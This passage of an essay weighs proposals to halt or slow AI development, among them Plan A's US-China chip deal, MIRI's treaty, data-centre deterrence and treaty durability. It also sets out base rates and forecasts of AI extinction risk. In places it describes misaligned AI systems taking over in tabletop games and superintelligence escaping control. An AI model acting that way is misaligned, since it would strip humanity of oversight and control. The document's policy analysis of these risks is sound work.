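| 1% | 18% | 11% | 22 years | 11% |
| 3% | 46% | 21% | 12 years | 19% |
| 6% | 71% | 30% | 7 years | 24% |
| 10% | 88% | 36% | 4 years | 27% |

A rule much like Binder's gives the best time to end the Halt, with the collapse of the agreement replacing extinction from other causes. If the agreement collapses at rate *h*, safety research lowers the risk at rate *r*, and the risk after a collapse is *F*, governments should end the Halt when the remaining risk has fallen to *hF* / (*h* + *r*).

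Two people who agree on how dangerous superintelligence is can disagree about whether to stop AI for four years or forty only because they expect treaties to last different lengths of time. The table sets the risk after a collapse at 40 percent in every case. Longer Halts would look better if safety research done during the Halt still helped after a collapse, and worse if unused chips piled up in the meantime.

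### A deal that aims to finish by 2040

Fear of collapse shaped the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, the slowdown proposal that would move superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. At its centre is a deal over chips between the US and China, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a contributor to the plan, summarises in three steps:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies can design them and only a few factories can make them.
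2. They find the existing chips, most of which sit in data centres the size of small cities. Customer records help them trace the rest.
3. They move all of these chips to licensed data centres, where each country can check what the other is doing.

The plan's makers expect to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. They assume that each country will cheat as much as it can, so the other 1.5 percent could end up in a secret military project. They calculate that such a project would take more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. In their example, the project has the computing power of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with the equivalent of about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, according to the AI Futures Project's replies to readers. They put the cheating country's chance of winning below 10 percent and conclude that cheating wouldn't be worth it. A reader of the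 AI Futures Project's blog disagreed, arguing that China would gain from slowing the US down even if its secret project never won.

Kokotajlo also argues that anyone who thinks a secret project with 1 percent of the world's chips could produce superintelligence in two years should think that the big companies, with the other 99 percent, could do it in a few months. That belief makes a slowdown look unenforceable, but it also makes the present race look much more dangerous. The argument is sound, though it doesn't make cheating any easier to catch.

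Once the chips are under inspection, both countries raise the permitted level of AI capability together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI matches top human experts. These systems run under guard in secure data centres and spend years working on alignment. If the systems don't solve it, the pause can continue indefinitely.

The plan's makers also considered shutting down AI development altogether, which they call Plan S. They treat it as a serious option that might even be better, but they prefer limited progress, mainly because they expect any shutdown to collapse eventually and the race to resume. Astral Codex Ten cites the two START treaties on nuclear weapons and the Iran nuclear deal as precedents and concludes that the world should get what it wants from a deal within a decade or two.

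The hidden chips are another reason for a deadline, since a secret project could win if it had several decades. Chips and algorithms also improve, so a dangerous system might eventually need only a university's computers. Other dangers accumulate while everyone waits, as in Binder's model. Kokotajlo adds that the inspected projects can stay ahead of a secret one if they keep advancing, and that people could enjoy large economic benefits from human-level AI without taking most of the risk.

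Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the makers of Plan A put the chance of the deal collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. This is equivalent to 6.3 percent a year. At that annual rate, and with the invented figures above, the total risk is about 26 percent for a ten-year deal and 30.5 percent for a 20-year deal, compared with 30 percent without a deal.

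Kokotajlo says he would lean towards something like Plan S if he became convinced that deals could last for decades. He also puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if Plan A happens.

Some of the plan's readers think a long stop would go better than he expects. One argued that the next hundred years might bring as much progress towards peace and democracy as Europe has made since 1926. If the US and China of 2126 got on as well as France and Germany do now, restarting AI development would be much safer. On this view, waiting helps even without alignment research, and if the stop collapsed after fifty good years, that would be less dangerous than today's race. The argument relies on a hopeful reading of history. A similar forecast made in 1926 about the next twenty years would have been wrong, because of the Second World War.

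### Chips that pile up

Plan A restricts algorithms but lets companies keep building data centres, because the economy needs them and safety methods may need a lot of computing power. If the deal collapses, everyone can use the accumulated chips to race. Researchers use the term "compute overhang" for computing power that builds up while rules or missing techniques prevent its use for more capable AI.

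Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates how fast an intelligence explosion (a burst of progress driven by AI improving AI) would be if the Plan A deal collapsed. Under Plan A, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 25 times faster, and in 2040 about 600 times faster. Progress that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, too fast for any government to respond.

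The plan's main protection is that each country could destroy the other's new data centres if the deal broke down. Two alternatives would avoid building the overhang.

Tom Davidson of Forethought suggests banning new data centres while allowing algorithms to improve. If the deal then collapsed, companies would need years to build more data centres. Kokotajlo called this very reasonable and said he would be happy with it, but he prefers his own version for several reasons. Nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI system break safety methods more often than bigger versions of old ones do. And an alignment method that needs ten times as much computing would be practical only with plenty of chips.

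Another proposal, from a reader, is for governments to dismantle the industry by destroying many of the existing chips, the factories, and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The reader estimated that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years if the agreement collapsed, which would give diplomats time to revive it. China's attempts to build these machines suggest that recovery would be slow. A second reader cited a Reuters report that a Chinese team, after years of effort, had finished a prototype of the most advanced kind of lithography machine in 2025 but had not yet made working chips with it.

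The AI Futures Project replied that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner a much bigger advantage if few other chips existed. The reader answered that chips wear out after about five years and that spies would probably discover the hidden project. The proposal would certainly destroy an enormous industry and cause a stock market crash.

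Bostrom, whose models favour a short pause just before launch, also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A pause that comes too early may convince people that pausing is pointless, so they reject a better-timed one later. If it comes too late, dangerous systems may already be in use. Any pause could push research into secret or military programmes, and the powers governments gain to enforce it could themselves be dangerous. A temporary pause could also become permanent. Some of these problems can arise even if the agreement holds, so a model that counts only the agreement's collapse as a failure misses some of the ways a Halt can go wrong.

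### MIRI's treaty and breakout time

MIRI's researchers want a longer stop than Plan A and have designed their treaty to make a collapse less dangerous. In nuclear diplomacy, breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough material for one bomb if it abandoned its promises. The Iran deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year, according to the American government at the time. For AI, breakout time is how long a country would need to build superintelligence after leaving a Halt. Inspections protect other countries only if those countries can detect the breakout and respond within that time.

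*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes lengthening breakout time by banning the largest training runs before AI can automate AI research. The ban would apply to any run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would not. Companies have already trained models above the ban's threshold, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing AI.

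Members would find existing chips by combining supply records, electricity use, intelligence reports, inspections and whistleblowers. They would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. The research ban matters because a country that leaves the treaty with good algorithms might break out quickly even with few chips.

Under Plan A, the world waits for years with AI at the level of top experts, close to superintelligence. Kokotajlo's example is a country that is one year away in 2029 and might be one month away in 2033. MIRI's version would keep the world further from superintelligence, but it would give up expert-level AI's economic benefits and its help with alignment. It would also get weaker as algorithms improve, because the same 10²⁴ FLOP would train a more capable model each year. Governments could lower the threshold, but they would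 have to renegotiate the treaty's most contentious number.

Countries that don't join could also undermine a pause. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China paused without enforcing the ban on others, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. So the US and China would lead the coalition and run its executive council, which could add other powerful states. They would attract other countries with security guarantees and access to AI for permitted uses. Holdouts would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort the coalition would disrupt their AI projects.

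The last resort for enforcing a Halt is sabotage, so a Halt depends on the same kind of threat as Threat of Sabotage, though against a weaker target and with most of the powerful countries on the same side. The MIRI researchers think a sufficiently worried coalition led by the US and China could enforce a Halt this way. That is plausible against small countries but less so against a nuclear power such as Russia.

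### Does each side have to cheat?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do the same. Many people think a pause is impossible because every country would gain by cheating, whatever the others did, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

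The argument starts from two assumptions held by people who want the US to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, a race would be extremely dangerous for both the US and its rival. The country falling behind might start a war before it lost, the winner might lose control of its system, and a government that kept control might no longer be answerable to its citizens. Two governments that understood all this would both prefer halting together to racing.

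Invented scores make the difference clear. They show how good each outcome is for one of the two governments:

| | The other side halts | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| We halt | 10 | 0 |
| We race | 8 | 4 |

If the other side halts, halting is better than racing, because even a solo race might end in losing control. If the other side races, racing is better. The choice therefore depends on *q*, the probability that the other side will halt. If halting together scores 10, racing alone 8, racing side by side 4 and halting alone 0, then halting is better when 10*q* > 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above two-thirds. If racing side by side looked more dangerous and scored 1 instead of 4, the threshold would fall to one-third. Inspections help by raising *q*, and fear of AI helps by lowering the trust governments need.

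But if a government thinks it can align superintelligence easily, a successful solo race might score 12. Racing is then better whatever the other side does, which turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. So the argument works only on governments that take loss of control seriously, or that don't but fear war enough to make up for it.

One reader of Plan A objected that governments would set a treaty's limit where they thought it safest for everyone, but each could still gain an advantage by going slightly past it. If they feared AI more, the reader argued, they would agree on a lower limit and then cheat on that one. Another reader replied that countries sometimes keep promises even when they would benefit from breaking them. The objection is a good one against treaties that allow AI up to a limit, as Plan A does. It applies less to a limit set far below what would help a country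 dominate others, because a country would gain little by slightly exceeding it.

China may also see the situation differently from Katzke and Futerman. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in electric cars, batteries, electricity generation and robots. It doubts that such a confident country would accept one of the most invasive deals in history to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect.

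### Holding data centres hostage

Plan A's protection against a collapse is mutually assured compute destruction, which Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes as a version of the idea behind Threat of Sabotage. Each country could disable the other's new chips, for example with chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival. As a cruder backup, the US would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking anybody's homeland. Other countries could host the data centres if Mongolia or Canada refused.

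Kokotajlo wants a threat that would hurt the country carrying it out enough that nobody uses it in a trade dispute, but that is still credible enough to stop a rival's intelligence explosion. Both requirements are hard to meet for long. Suppose the US would lose 10 units if its new data centres were destroyed, and 100 units from Chinese dominance or extinction. The US should then carry out the threat if it thinks the rival's project has more than a 10 percent chance of leading to such a disaster. Once AI runs most of the economy, the loss from the data centres might be 40 units, and the US should tolerate any risk up to 40 percent. A rival could then openly start a project with a 30 percent chance of disaster without anyone stopping it.

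Kokotajlo accepts that something like this could happen. He describes a future US president who thinks alignment is solved and presses ahead while other countries are too unsure to destroy the data centres. He argues that this would still be an improvement because the world would have had several slower years to prepare.

Nuclear deterrence has a clearer signal, because radar can show that missiles are in the air and each side knows that the other can see them. *Is it Actually a Deal?* compares the AI version to a nuclear standoff in which a panel of experts, notorious for disagreeing, must decide whether a launch has happened. A government might then fail to act on a real danger or act on a false one. The critique also points out that a country whose economy depended less on AI chips could gain by deliberately triggering the destruction.

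Friedman argues that neither side has much reason to launch a nuclear first strike, because the other's forces can survive an attack and strike back, but that data centres in foreign countries would be both valuable and vulnerable. In a crisis, each government might want to seize or destroy the other's before losing its own, which makes a false alarm more dangerous.

Both objections are stronger against Threat of Sabotage as Barnett and Scher describe it, because it may have no inspectors to show what a project is doing and no agreed way to destroy chips without bombing a rival's territory. Plan A would provide both, but it has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach the point of destroying chips. *Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose and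 would be glad to adopt a better procedure.

The inspections could also outlast their purpose. According to a calculation in the same critique, governments would be able to read nearly everything that people and businesses do with AI. Plan A would cap computing power with a full privacy guarantee at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, and computing power with no guarantee at 100 billion, a million times as much. Kokotajlo answered that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that monitoring would be worse in a race. One reader thought governments would always prefer the version of any plan that gave them more power, so they might accept the deal and drop its safeguards. The agreement would then have broken down through abuse, even though it still appeared to be working.

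### How long agreements last

The yearly chance of collapse decides much of the argument, and history offers some evidence about it. Three well-known arms control agreements have ended in the past decade:

| Agreement | Took effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, US and Soviet Union | June 1988 | The US withdrew in August 2019, accusing Russia of building a banned missile |
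| New START, US and Russia | February 2011 | Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal, Iran and six powers | January 2016 | The US left in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 |

These agreements lasted a combined total of about 45 years before they broke down, counting New START up to its suspension. That is one breakdown every 15 years, or 6.6 percent a year. At that rate, the total risk in the invented example of a 20-year Halt is 31 percent, slightly higher than with no Halt.

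But these three are famous because they failed. If we add two nuclear treaties that still stand, the partial test ban of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, the rate falls to 1.8 percent a year and the total risk to 16 percent. Five treaties are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the result depends on which treaties count as similar and what counts as a breakdown. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and built nuclear weapons, yet the treaty survived, whereas a Halt might not survive a similar defection.

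Steven Hoffman and colleagues combined 82 quantitative studies of treaties in 2022 and found that most treaties, except those on trade and finance, had failed to produce their intended effects. In the other areas, including security, an enforcement mechanism was the only design choice that seemed able to make treaties work better. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight and that verified compliance has declined for thirty years. Both Plan A and MIRI's treaty include inspections and penalties, so they should do better than the average treaty if governments use these provisions.

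The history of military alliances shows how often countries keep promises when doing so is hard. Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2018 that states honoured their alliance commitments in war only about half the time between 1816 and 2003, with a rate of 66 percent before 1945 and 22 percent afterwards. These figures probably understate how reliable alliances are, because enemies tend to attack when they expect allies to stay out, and the data leave out attacks that alliances deterred. A Halt's successes would be similarly hard to see.

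Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 no longer exist. Julia Gray judged that about half of the international economic organisations she examined were functioning, a tenth were dead, and the remaining 38 percent were "zombies" that continued to operate without making progress on their goals. A zombie inspectorate would be especially dangerous for a Halt, because governments would think it was still monitoring the data centres.

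The physical similarities between these cases and AI are encouraging. Like uranium enrichment plants, large data centres are expensive, rare and hard to hide. But Schwab, in *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, describes AI as a field that inspectors can't adequately examine by physical means, and algorithms are the clearest example. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, goes further and argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a class of weapons whose numbers a treaty can cap. It expects China to use any agreement to slow others down while speeding up its own work, and compares this to Germany's behaviour under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's in the Cold War.

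The nuclear test ban shows what can happen when inspectors can't see part of the problem. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year and the US wanted seven. They never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where others could detect them, but allowed them underground, where both countries went on testing for decades. Governments that couldn't agree on how to inspect AI research might similarly limit large training runs but not work on algorithms.

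Most nuclear arms control agreements have also had only two parties. START alone took nine years to negotiate, as MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes. An agreement to limit the arsenals of several countries would be completely new, according to Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Arms Control* (2025). A Halt would need to bind every country capable of building a dangerous system.

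The US and Russia could leave the INF Treaty without much immediate danger because each already had enough nuclear weapons to deter the other. Leaving a Halt, however, could bring superintelligence within months, so governments would have much more to gain by cheating. They would also have a stronger reason to keep the agreement if they believed that superintelligence would probably escape control. We can't tell from past treaties which effect would be larger.

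Past collapses suggest how to make an agreement sturdier. The Iran deal, which the US Senate never ratified, ended after one American election, while the INF Treaty, which it did ratify, lasted 31 years. Friedman recommends starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and withdrawal periods, backed by domestic laws that can survive a change of leader. Kokotajlo has moved some way in this direction and now thinks the US should regulate its own companies before asking China to do the same. He suggests, for example, requiring companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and training. Such a rule would remain in force if a treaty failed, so the collapse would be less abrupt.

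Leadership changes also caused trouble in the roughly ten tabletop games that began with the US and China already interested in a deal like Plan A. These games went much better on average than the others, but in about two of them, governments limited computing power without making research public, and safety work made little progress. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned systems took over. In another game, the systems were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

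The yearly chance of collapse would probably change over time, although the invented example holds it constant. The review *plan a by ai 2040* expects the deal to grow more stable, partly because lie detectors may eventually work on people, and anyone planning to cheat would then need an excuse for refusing a test. Fading fear could have the opposite effect. If a frightening accident led governments to agree to a Halt, and the Halt then prevented any more accidents, leaders twenty years later would know the danger only from history books.

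## Where do the probabilities come from?

The estimated yearly chance that a Halt would collapse depended heavily on which past treaties were counted. This kind of estimate is a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases. Forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it for whatever makes the new case different. The hard part is choosing the set, which statisticians call the reference class. This is especially hard for superintelligence because nobody has ever built one.

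### Borrowed comparisons

If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2) as a starting estimate of its chance in the next trial. The estimate is never zero, which is sensible because a run of safe trials doesn't prove that the next one will be safe. The table applies the rule to several classes that people have compared with superintelligence.

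| Comparison class | Record | Starting figure |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that transformed whole economies | no human extinction in 24 cases | 4% |
| Experiments that scientists checked beforehand for a chance of destroying the world | no disaster in 3 cases | 20% |
| Wild mammal species since 1500 | about 85 extinct out of 6,000 | 1.4% |
| Other human species alive 100,000 years ago | 4 extinct out of 4 | 83% |
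| Space Shuttle flights | 2 lost out of 135 | 2% |

The 24 technologies come from a list by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar that begins with the farming of plants. The three experiments are the first nuclear test, which some physicists feared might ignite the atmosphere, and two particle colliders. The 20 percent figure for these experiments is almost entirely an artefact of Laplace's rule, because three safe trials provide very little evidence.

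The starting figure runs from about 1 percent to 83 percent depending on the reference class, and choosing a class already assumes most of what is in dispute. Someone who picks technologies assumes that superintelligence will be a tool, like the steam engine, while someone who picks human species assumes it will be a rival with its own aims, which makes the fate of the Neanderthals look relevant. Even the figure for human species is disputable, since Neanderthals interbred with our ancestors and climate may have contributed to their disappearance.

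The technology record is also weak evidence because nobody would be here to count an invention that had wiped out humanity. Every surviving civilisation therefore finds zero such inventions in its past. The species rows don't have this problem, because people can observe the extinction of other species.

Industrial accidents show how often people lose control of complicated machines they believe they understand. After the Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Over the whole program, about 1 in 68 flights ended in the loss of a shuttle. This record shows how often complicated systems fail and how badly insiders can misjudge them, but each accident killed seven people, so it doesn't show how often a failure would kill everyone.

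### A base rate that stopped working

AI recently gave forecasters a test of a base rate. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for solving each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, a rate of 4 percent a year.

In late summer 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2027 and by 2030. The median answers among 277 experts were 10 percent and 20 percent, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). A base rate of 4 percent a year gives 9 percent by the end of 2027 and 19 percent by the end of 2030. Experts who gave low figures often cited the record of one in seven, while those who gave high ones mostly ignored it or argued that AI had changed the situation.

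In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best known of the seven, and the proof passed a computer check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a remark that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. Things with a 10 percent chance do happen, so this one result doesn't prove the panel wrong, but other forecasts about AI and mathematics missed in the same direction. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

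The old rate measured how fast human mathematicians work, so it stopped being relevant when AI began doing mathematics too. People who expect superintelligence to be dangerous similarly argue that the record of past technologies is not relevant to it, because superintelligence would be a different kind of technology.

### The tournament

The most careful attempt to estimate the probability of extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-range questions, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence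 of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined groups of their own type. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of argument and new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

The forecasts distinguished extinction from catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent, and the AI experts' was 3 percent, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025). The median among specialists in existential risk was 4.75 percent. Because the groups were small and their answers varied widely, the 95 percent confidence interval for the AI experts' median is wide, from about 0.5 to 10 percent.

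The organisers had hoped that the gap between the two sides would narrow, but months of argument hardly changed either group's views. The institute then tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 as 20 percent among the concerned and 0.12 percent among the sceptics. Neither side moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds, but one of the best they found would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

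The two groups were much closer about the long run. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned a 40 percent chance, that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years, through extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. So part of their disagreement about this century is over how fast things will happen, which later events can test.

### How the forecasters did

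By 2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On average across four AI milestones, the superforecasters had given the actual outcome a probability of 9.7 percent and the experts 24.6 percent. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Both groups overestimated progress on some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got.

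The data are only weak evidence that the superforecasters' low figure for extinction is also wrong. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a participant's accuracy and their view of the long-term risks. A forecaster's error on a mathematics benchmark is little evidence that they have misjudged what a superintelligence would do, which depends far more on alignment than on the speed of AI progress.

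Later forecasts also underestimated the speed of AI progress. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd scored 18 months of such predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

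### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey reaches many more people than a tournament, but each person spends only a few minutes on the question. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They split the sample at random between three versions of a question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", to see how much the wording mattered.

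| Wording | Median | Share who put the risk above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| Caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| Caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet its median estimate was twice as high, which looks like the conjunction fallacy again. However, the effect is smaller than the medians make it look. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, so a difference of only four percentage points in the share of answers above 10 percent was enough to double the median.

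Averages were more sensitive to wording. When a separate question asked respondents to divide 100 percent among five outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, they gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" an average of 9 percent. When a question asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, the average was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Wording affected dates far more. The median year was 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines being able to take over every occupation, although the two descriptions are nearly the same.

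The survey has drawn criticism, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only 15 percent of the people contacted took part, and AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has ties to people who worry about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation didn't mention risk, that nearly everyone who started the survey finished it, and that the median among respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines was also 5 percent. This is a good reply to the charge that alarmed researchers dominated the sample, but it's unclear how much weight to give estimates from people who have hardly thought about the subject.

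Some respondents may also use "5 percent" to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The XPT's researchers tested this on members of the public. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events, such as death by lightning, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI dropped from a few percent to roughly 1 in 30 million. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but the difference between 3 and 5 percent is still too unreliable to base a policy on.

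Who answers the question matters at least as much as how it is worded. At a public event at Harvard, an audience that answered a version of the first question had a median between 40 and 60 percent. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports that 59 people attending a February 2026 meeting on existential risk gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5 to 95 percent. People who think the risk is tiny seldom choose to work on reducing it, which biases samples like this one upward. Selection can also bias estimates downward, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Either learning the arguments makes people worry, or worried people seek out the arguments, and a single survey can't distinguish these explanations.

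Asking language models for a probability doesn't help. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the same question. The models learned from text that people wrote, including text about these surveys, so their answers are far from 241 independent opinions.

### The 2026 panel

LEAP's newest estimates of catastrophe are more useful because they are conditional on how fast AI improves. Between May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' median estimates under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

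| By the year | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The same experts put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent if progress is rapid. They thought smaller disasters were much more likely, and gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion.

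Calculating the overall risk requires a probability for each scenario. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and rapid progress had a 20 percent chance, the risk by 2100 would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 percent. If rapid progress had a 60 percent chance, the risk would be 6.8 percent. The forecasters' poor record on speed does matter here, because AI has repeatedly advanced faster than they predicted, so their own conditional estimates imply a higher overall risk than they would have given a few years ago.

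LEAP first reported a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. Readers then pointed out that the question had asked what share of panelists would later choose the rapid scenario as the best description of events, which is different from the probability that rapid progress occurs. *Introducing LEAP* includes the institute's correction.

### War between great powers

War, unlike superintelligence, has many past cases, but scholars disagree about how to count them. The political scientist Graham Allison listed 16 rivalries over the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 ended in war. People often apply that 75 percent base rate to the US and China. Critics dispute which rivalries belong on the list and whether the "rising" powers were really rising. Only two of the 16, the Cold War and the growth of German influence in Europe since 1990, fall entirely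 after the invention of nuclear weapons, and neither ended in war. Laplace's rule gives a 25 percent chance of war for that class, but two cases are weak evidence.

Estimates of how often arms races lead to war also depend on how researchers count cases. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 (82 percent) became wars, compared with 3 (4 percent) of the other 71. If arms races caused that difference, there would be a very strong case against any policy that started one. But Wallace counted each pair of countries in the World Wars as a separate case, so a few wars supplied many of his 23. In 1983 Paul Diehl merged such cases and measured arms races differently. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed an arms race became wars, and that roughly three-quarters of the wars in his data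 had no arms race before them.

Both figures are chances of war per serious dispute, so they don't measure how often an arms race leads to a dispute. If an AI race had a 30 percent chance of leading to a serious dispute, Wallace's count would imply a 25 percent chance of war and Diehl's about 8 percent.

### Nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Applying Laplace's rule of succession to those 81 years gives a chance of about 1.2 percent that someone will in the next year. The engineer Martin Hellman instead considered how often crises like the one over Cuba in 1962 occur and how often they would escalate. In 2008 he estimated the yearly chance of a world war starting this way at between 0.02 and 0.5 percent, a 25-fold range.

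Surveys of specialists have produced higher figures. In 2005 the US senator Richard Lugar asked arms control experts for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and the average answer was 29 percent. No attack occurred in that time, but this is only mild evidence that the estimate was too high, because it implied a 71 percent chance of a decade without one.

The biggest dispute is over how to count near misses. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. One historian may count this as a war that almost happened, which raises the estimated yearly risk of nuclear war, and another as a safeguard that worked, which lowers it.

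In 2022, XPT superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4 percent chance and an AI catastrophe a 2.13 percent chance, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. LEAP's experts now attribute about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow.

### How long dictatorships last

No past dictatorship has been permanent, so lock-in has no historical precedent. The political scientist Barbara Geddes found in 1999 that military regimes had lasted about 9 years on average, regimes built around one person 15, and single-party regimes 23. If single-party regimes collapsed at a constant rate consistent with that 23-year average, about 1 in 80 would last a century.

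Such averages come out too low if they leave out regimes that are still in power, some of which are among the oldest. The Communist parties of North Korea and China have ruled since the late 1940s. The count also depends on what ends a dictatorship. Tsarist and Communist rule in Russia, separated by a few months of provisional government in 1917, are two regimes by Geddes's method. Someone interested in how long people live without political freedom might count them as one spell of several centuries.

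A more serious objection is that AI could remove the things that bring dictators down. Rulers die, their rivals fight over the succession, and their soldiers may refuse to shoot. A regime with obedient machines as soldiers and officials would have fewer of these problems, and a world government would also have no foreign enemies. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could preserve a set of values for millions of years.

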